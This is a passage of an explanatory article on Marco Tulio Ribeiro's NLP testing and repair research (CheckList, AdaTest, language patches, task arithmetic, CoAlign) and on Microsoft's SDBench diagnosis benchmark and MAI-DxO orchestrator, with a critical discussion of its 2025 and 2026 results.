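|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
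| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, though a new rater gave nearly identical results overall. Most of the gain in bugs found came from the list alone, which suggests that testers mainly needed a reminder of what to test. Templates multiplied the number of test cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a small difference between groups of only six people.

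### The case against relying on accuracy

Ribeiro's papers repeatedly discuss the weaknesses of held-out accuracy. The 2018 paper on rewording called it useful but insufficient. *Beyond Accuracy* concludes that "accuracy on benchmarks is not sufficient for evaluating NLP models", and adds that a single score doesn't show where a model fails or how to fix it.

Negation is the best example of how high accuracy on held-out data can hide a model's failures. About 18% of the held-out film reviews contained a negation, and BERT and RoBERTa labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of those correctly. But BERT failed 84.8% of the test sentences in which the negation came late, and both models failed more than 95% of sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. In a real review, other words often reveal the writer's opinion, so a model can reach the right label without understanding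 "not". Short sentences written to test negation remove those clues.

Ribeiro and his co-authors therefore want testers to write tests without considering how a model works or what it was trained on. Testers can then use the same tests to compare several models, including a supplier's. The researchers propose this method as a supplement to benchmarks. They also warn against reading too much into a passed test. The commercial services passed simple fairness tests, such as staying neutral on "I am a black woman", but the researchers concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such easy tests.

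### AdaTest

CheckList still depends on a person to imagine what might go wrong. According to NLP Summit's announcement for Ribeiro's talk *Adaptive Testing of NLP models*, CheckList's biggest barriers are human effort and creativity. The talk was about AdaTest, which gives much of that work to a language model. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 as the language model.

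The tester begins with a few tests on one topic. The model being tested may pass them all. The software puts about seven of them into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones. The software runs these on the model and sorts them with the worst failures first. The tester reads only the top few, throws out any invalid ones, and files the rest by topic. The next prompt favours the tests that failed worst or came closest to failing, so the suggestions gradually move towards the model's weak points. One user began with "This is not good", which the model correctly gave a zero probability of being positive. Suggested complaints about pizza and then Thai escargot raised that probability to 0.28 and then 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" raised it to 0.94.

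The tester's judgement matters because GPT-3 can be wrong about what the model should do. For instance, it suggested that "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, and the tester rejected this.

Ten experts tested a commercial sentiment service and a program that completes sentences, using AdaTest and CheckList for eight minutes each at a time. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, and did worse with it in only one of 80 sessions. Another 24 people, with no technical background, looked for harmless political statements that a content filter wrongly labeled toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool that only showed the filter's response as they typed. They always used AdaTest second, so they had already practiced, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that practice could account for at most a 2.5-fold improvement.

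The content filter study also showed that it matters who does the testing. Participants wrote statements for their own political side and for the other side, and independent raters from each side judged whether they might post those statements themselves. Raters approved about twice as many statements when the writer was from their own side.

### Repairing a model with its failed tests

AdaTest's users also fine-tune the model on the tests it failed, which means training it a little further, and then look for failures again. The second search is essential because the first repair often goes too far. One sentiment model treated neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. After fine-tuning, it called almost every statement about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban", which the testers counted as negative. They discovered this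 shortcut by testing again and removed it with more fine-tuning.

A test is less useful once a model has trained on it, because the model may pass by having learned those examples and not the ability they were meant to test. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* describes such tests as ones that "no longer represent test data but rather training data". This is a serious problem with CheckList, whose tests take hours to write, but AdaTest lets the tester generate new ones quickly.

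In one trial, a team had spent three months on a program that finds tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList and had generated extra training data with GPT-3. Its program had an F1 score of 0.66 on unseen data. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the program finds most of the real tasks and raises few false alarms. Four hours with AdaTest raised the score to 0.77 on the same data.

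The main limit of these tests is that a model can pass them and still have bugs. The clearest evidence comes from Ribeiro and Lundberg's own results. In 2020, Microsoft's sentiment service had failed only 4% and 0% of the CheckList cases on two of the topics in the expert study, but people using AdaTest found many failures on both. The service correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral. Microsoft also acknowledges that several rounds of repair cannot guarantee that every shortcut is gone.

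### Corrections in plain English

Fine-tuning needs many examples to convey what a person could say in a sentence. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022), which Ribeiro co-wrote, describes a method that lets developers write the sentence instead, as a "patch". Each patch has the form "if $c$, then $q$", for example "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". This patch should apply to "The tacos were the bomb" but not to a sentence about the authorities finding a real bomb in a restaurant.

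The corrected output for an input $x$ is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\, I(x,q) + [1-g(x,c)]\, f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original model's probability for a label, $g(x,c)$ is the estimated probability that the condition holds, and $I(x,q)$ is a new prediction that takes the patch into account. Suppose the original model gives the tacos sentence a 0.20 probability of being positive, the new prediction is 0.95, and $g$ is 0.90. The combined probability is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875. For the sentence about the authorities, $g$ should be close to zero, so the original prediction barely changes.

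The researchers trained $g$ and $I$ on artificial examples with made-up words such as "wug", whose meanings changed from one example to the next, so the model could get the label right only by reading the patch. Developers could then add or delete patches without training the model further.

In one experiment, a model had to decide whether a text described two people as married. Seven patches, such as "If $p_1$ and $p_2$ have a son, then label is positive", raised its F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9 out of 100. Fine-tuning took more than 100 labelled examples to match this. But six of the seven patches lowered the score when used alone, because the model applied them to the wrong texts. They worked better together because the system uses only the patch that fits best, and $g$ was better at ranking patches than at judging a single one. Because it uses one patch at a time, the system also can't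 combine two facts, such as that caviar is a food and that overpowering food is bad.

### Adding and subtracting skills

Gabriel Ilharco, then at the University of Washington, led a project that repairs a model by doing arithmetic on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike CheckList or AdaTest, this needs access to the inside of the model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector for a task $t$ as the change that fine-tuning makes to every weight:

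$$\tau_t = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}}^t - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \lambda\tau$$

Here $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}^t$ is the weights after it. $\lambda$ sets the size of the edit, and the researchers chose it by trying values on held-out data. If a model had just two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and fine-tuning moved them to 0.70 and −0.30, the task vector would be (0.20, −0.10). Adding this vector to the original weights with $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it moves the weights in the opposite direction, to 0.30 and −0.10.

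Subtracting a task vector can weaken an unwanted behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Its toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and it became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning the original model on harmless comments instead reduced toxic outputs only to 1.8%.

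Adding task vectors combines skills. Ilharco and colleagues took eight versions of an image model, each fine-tuned for one task, such as reading digits or recognising traffic signs. When they added two task vectors to the original model, the result reached on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised versions. With all eight, the best combination reached 91.2%.

The subtraction result may not carry over to larger models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors did not effectively remove toxicity from Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's explanation is that a toxicity vector also contains changes common to many kinds of fine-tuning, so subtracting it removes useful abilities too. Removing these common changes from the vector before subtracting it worked better.

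### What "alignment" means in the 2023 paper

Repairs can also undo each other when several people correct the same model. For example, if one user teaches a sentiment model that statements about religion are neutral, the model may classify "I love Islam" as neutral, even though another user has taught it that "I love" is positive. *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) proposes a system, CoAlign, to prevent such conflicts.

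In AI research, alignment usually means making a system act as people intend. The paper starts from that broad aim but uses a much narrower definition, which concerns whether a model gives the correct labels and does not involve its goals. A user has a concept $C$, a set of inputs such as all sentences that mention religion. The model $\hat f$ is aligned within the concept if $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in $C$, where $f(x)$ is the correct label. In an earlier version, *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) used the same condition but wrote of a model that could "solve" the concept.

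CoAlign trains a small local model on each user's concept, alongside a shared global model. GPT-3 writes new examples on which the two are likely to disagree, and the user labels them. Each label corrects whichever model was wrong, and the process stops when CoAlign finds no more disagreements. After a user adds a concept, CoAlign compares the global model with the other users' local models to check whether the change has broken anything.

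Khani and Ribeiro tested CoAlign on six concepts that AdaTest had supposedly fixed in a model for spotting duplicate questions. CoAlign quickly found about five more kinds of bug in each. For example, the model treated "How can I become a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as the same question. Khani and Ribeiro also checked 50 cases in which teaching the model a second concept had changed its answer on the first. With AdaTest's data, 24 of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 7 with CoAlign's.

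The definition assumes that every input has one correct label. CoAlign can reveal a real disagreement between users, but it can't settle one, and it has no safeguard against a user who teaches the model something harmful. Even a single user may be unsure which label is correct. In a small trial, four people each worked on their own concept, such as how a sentiment model should treat statements about Islam. After several rounds, the remaining examples were so close to the boundary that none of the four could decide on the correct label.

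## Large language models and medical diagnosis, 2023 to 2026

In AdaTest and CoAlign, a large language model helped people test a smaller one. From 2023, Ribeiro also studied what large models could do themselves, first across many subjects and later in medicine.

### GPT-4 and tool use

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which Ribeiro co-wrote, argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can reason, plan and learn across many fields as well as a person can. The researchers tested a version that OpenAI had not yet released. Because it might have seen standard benchmark questions in training, they invented unusual tasks, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams and proving in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also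 reported failures, including arithmetic errors and difficulty with tasks that require planning ahead.

The main objection to the GPT-4 study is that outsiders could not check it. They had no access to the version the researchers used, OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, and many of the findings rested on single conversations that the researchers had picked. The researchers admitted that their approach was informal and subjective. Readers often can't tell whether a fault in the study is common or a fluke, as they could with CheckList, which counted failures over many similar cases.

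ART, which came out the same month, handles tasks that language models did badly on their own, such as exact calculation and looking up facts. It keeps a library of tasks worked out in steps, some of which call a tool such as a search engine or a program that runs code. For a new task, ART puts similar examples from the library into the prompt, and the model writes its own steps in the same format. When a step calls a tool, ART pauses the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. The model needs no extra training, and a person can correct faulty steps. On tasks outside the library, ART worked better on average than showing the model a few questions with their answers.

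### How the diagnosis benchmark works

By 2025 language models had near-perfect scores on US medical licensing exams, according to *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), King and Nori's announcement of Microsoft's diagnosis research. But those exams are mostly multiple choice, and each question supplies the relevant facts. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, told Reuters.

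Nori and colleagues, including Ribeiro, built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), a test in which the diagnostician has to ask for the facts of each case. It uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive.

Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The diagnostician, a person or a model, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

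A language model called the Gatekeeper answers the questions. It has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, but gives out only what a doctor could learn from that particular question or test. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work", so the diagnostician has to name the test. Often the published case does not mention the requested test. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but this was a clue that the real doctors had taken a different approach. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

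Another language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A 4 means that the main disease is right but a lesser detail is missing or slightly wrong, so treatment would hardly change. A score of 4 or higher counts as correct. The Judge ran on o3, an OpenAI model that was also being tested, so it might have favoured answers like its own. To check this, physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, half from the best AI system and half from people. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

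The benchmark also calculates how much each diagnosis costs. A run of questions counts as one $300 visit, which ends when the diagnostician orders a test. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. Suppose a doctor asks four questions, orders a blood test, asks two more questions and orders a scan. With invented prices of $50 for the blood test and $900 for the scan, the bill is 2 × $300 + $50 + $900 = $1,550. The benchmark's own prices are only approximate, but they penalise ordering every available test.

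### One model in five roles

The other half of the paper is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. An orchestrator is software that organises how a language model works through a task. This one has a single model play five members of a medical panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those diseases.
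- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests, or gives a diagnosis if it is certain enough. The method is not tied to a particular model, and it raised the accuracy of models from several companies.

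One patient in the benchmark was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitizer. When o3 worked alone, it fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the orchestrator, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, and the case cost $795 in total.

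The user can choose how much the panel may spend. The cheapest version answers from the opening sentences alone. In another version, the panel is given the estimated price of its tests and can cancel them. The most expensive version runs several panels separately, and another panel chooses among their answers.

### The 2025 results

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions to the same Gatekeeper and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

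| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Orchestrator with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Orchestrator with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Even the best physician, at 41%, did worse than GPT-4o, a model that was already a year old.

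Most of the lead over the physicians comes from o3 itself. Without a budget, the orchestrator raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though using several panels did produce a significant gain. Weaker models benefited more, and the average improvement across all models was 11 percentage points.

With o3, the orchestrator mainly saved money, about 70% in the budget version. However, the prompt for o3 alone told it to ask enough questions and request enough tests to reach a diagnosis, without mentioning cost. Adding a sentence asking it to economise might have reduced the difference.

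The models did all 304 cases, while the physicians did only the 56 most recent, which the developers had kept hidden from themselves until the system was finished. This doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, because the orchestrator without a budget scored 83.9% on those 56, slightly more than on the full set. But the budget version's reported 20% saving over physicians could be smaller on identical cases, because the orchestrator without a budget spent about 7% more per case on the 56 than on all 304.

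The hidden cases also address the worry that the models had memorised the answers. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, and the orchestrator did about as well on them as on the older cases.

### Why fourfold became twofold

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that its system was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. Critics soon objected that the physicians had been at a disadvantage. The Stack pointed out in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* that they were all generalists and could not consult search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

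The study banned searching because the cases are online, and a physician might have found the published diagnosis. Some search engines also add AI summaries, which could have given hints. King and Nori defended the ban as a fair test of "raw human performance". But the fourfold difference depended on the ban, and patients have little interest in how well their doctor diagnoses without reference material.

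The *Science* version of October 2026 also tested physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. It added a set of more typical cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these figures:

| Cases | Orchestrator | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83% | 36% with references, 22% without |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

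The system's score on the journal cases, 83%, had barely changed since 2025. The main change was in the physicians' score. Without references they scored 22%, about the same as the first group, and references raised that to 36%. The system was therefore right 2.3 times as often as physicians with references and 3.8 times as often as those without. Reuters wrote "more than twice", while *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) used the larger multiple, as earlier claims had. Twofold is the better summary, since doctors can normally look things up. If any of the physicians found a published case online, the 36% overstates how well they diagnose.

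The newer study used newer models and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) writes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the study's data show much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, and that the orchestrator adds to it. That fits the 2025 results for o3. A version tuned for cost diagnosed 81% of the journal cases correctly, for less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

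References address only part of the objection, because specialists, often in teams, normally handle cases this hard. Fox News was among the outlets to point out, in *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), that the study had no specialists working together. Nori and colleagues had already asked whether to compare an AI system with one doctor or with a whole hospital. King and Nori added that no single physician could master every field the journal covers. Both points are reasonable, but they explain why generalists score badly without showing that the system would beat a hospital team. The generalist is the right comparison for a remote clinic with no specialist nearby, but not for a large teaching hospital.

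The 2025 study also did not test physicians working with the system, although King and Nori describe AI as a complement to doctors. It is hard to predict how a doctor and the system would do together from their separate scores. In the study of joint decisions by Ribeiro, Bansal and colleagues, explanations often made people more likely to agree with a system even when it was wrong. A panel's fluent explanation of a mistaken diagnosis could likewise make a doctor more likely to accept it.

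### Rare diseases and healthy patients

The Stack asked whether Microsoft's system could diagnose only rare diseases rather than common ones. Nori and colleagues accepted much of this criticism. None of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. This matters for a tool that might one day advise the public, because most people who look up a headache have nothing serious.

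The system did almost as well on the emergency cases as on the journal cases, so its skill is not confined to rare diseases. Its score on the emergency cases was 1.7 times the physicians', a smaller lead than on the journal cases, because the physicians did better on cases closer to their ordinary work. Emergency patients are sicker on average than people visiting a family doctor, so good results in an emergency department would not show how often the system raises false alarms in a clinic.

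### Invented test results

The Gatekeeper's invented findings are a less obvious problem. Nori and colleagues asked physicians to review 508 of its replies, which included both real and invented findings. The physicians flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

One transcript in the paper shows why some doubt remains. A 63-year-old woman was short of breath and had thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and main blood vessels. The panel first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and then Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of a type of white blood cell. It ordered a cheap blood test for the immune disorder. The published case had no result for this test, so the Gatekeeper made up a normal one, and Erdheim-Chester moved to the top of the list. The panel then ordered a biopsy and named the cells that would prove the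 disease. The published case had no matching biopsy result either, so the Gatekeeper made up one with exactly those cells.

A reviewer could pass each of these replies, since a patient with that disease probably would have such a biopsy. But the Gatekeeper has access to the published diagnosis when it invents a result, so a diagnostician who orders the right confirming test may get a clearer answer than a real laboratory would give. Real samples can be too small or hard to interpret. Physicians and models used the same Gatekeeper, so this need not distort the comparison between them. It could still raise everyone's scores above what they would get with real patients, and it would most help those who order the most precise tests.

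### The planned hospital study

Neither version of the study involved treating patients, so, as EconoTimes stressed, the scores do not show whether the system would improve decisions or patients' health in a hospital. The 2025 version also did not account for a test's pain, its risk or the wait for its result, which matter to a doctor choosing between a scan and a biopsy.

Microsoft plans to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test the system on real patients. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. Reuters reported that the study would test how well the system judges the urgency of cases in emergency waiting rooms. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, wrote that the study had already begun, but Reuters described it as the next step and Microsoft gave no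 start date, so it was probably still in preparation in late October 2026.

The study would replace the Gatekeeper with people who forget or omit details and describe their symptoms badly. It would also include patients with minor complaints, which could give a first estimate of false alarms. To find out whether patients recover better when their doctors use the system, researchers would need a different design, in which some doctors have it and others do not.
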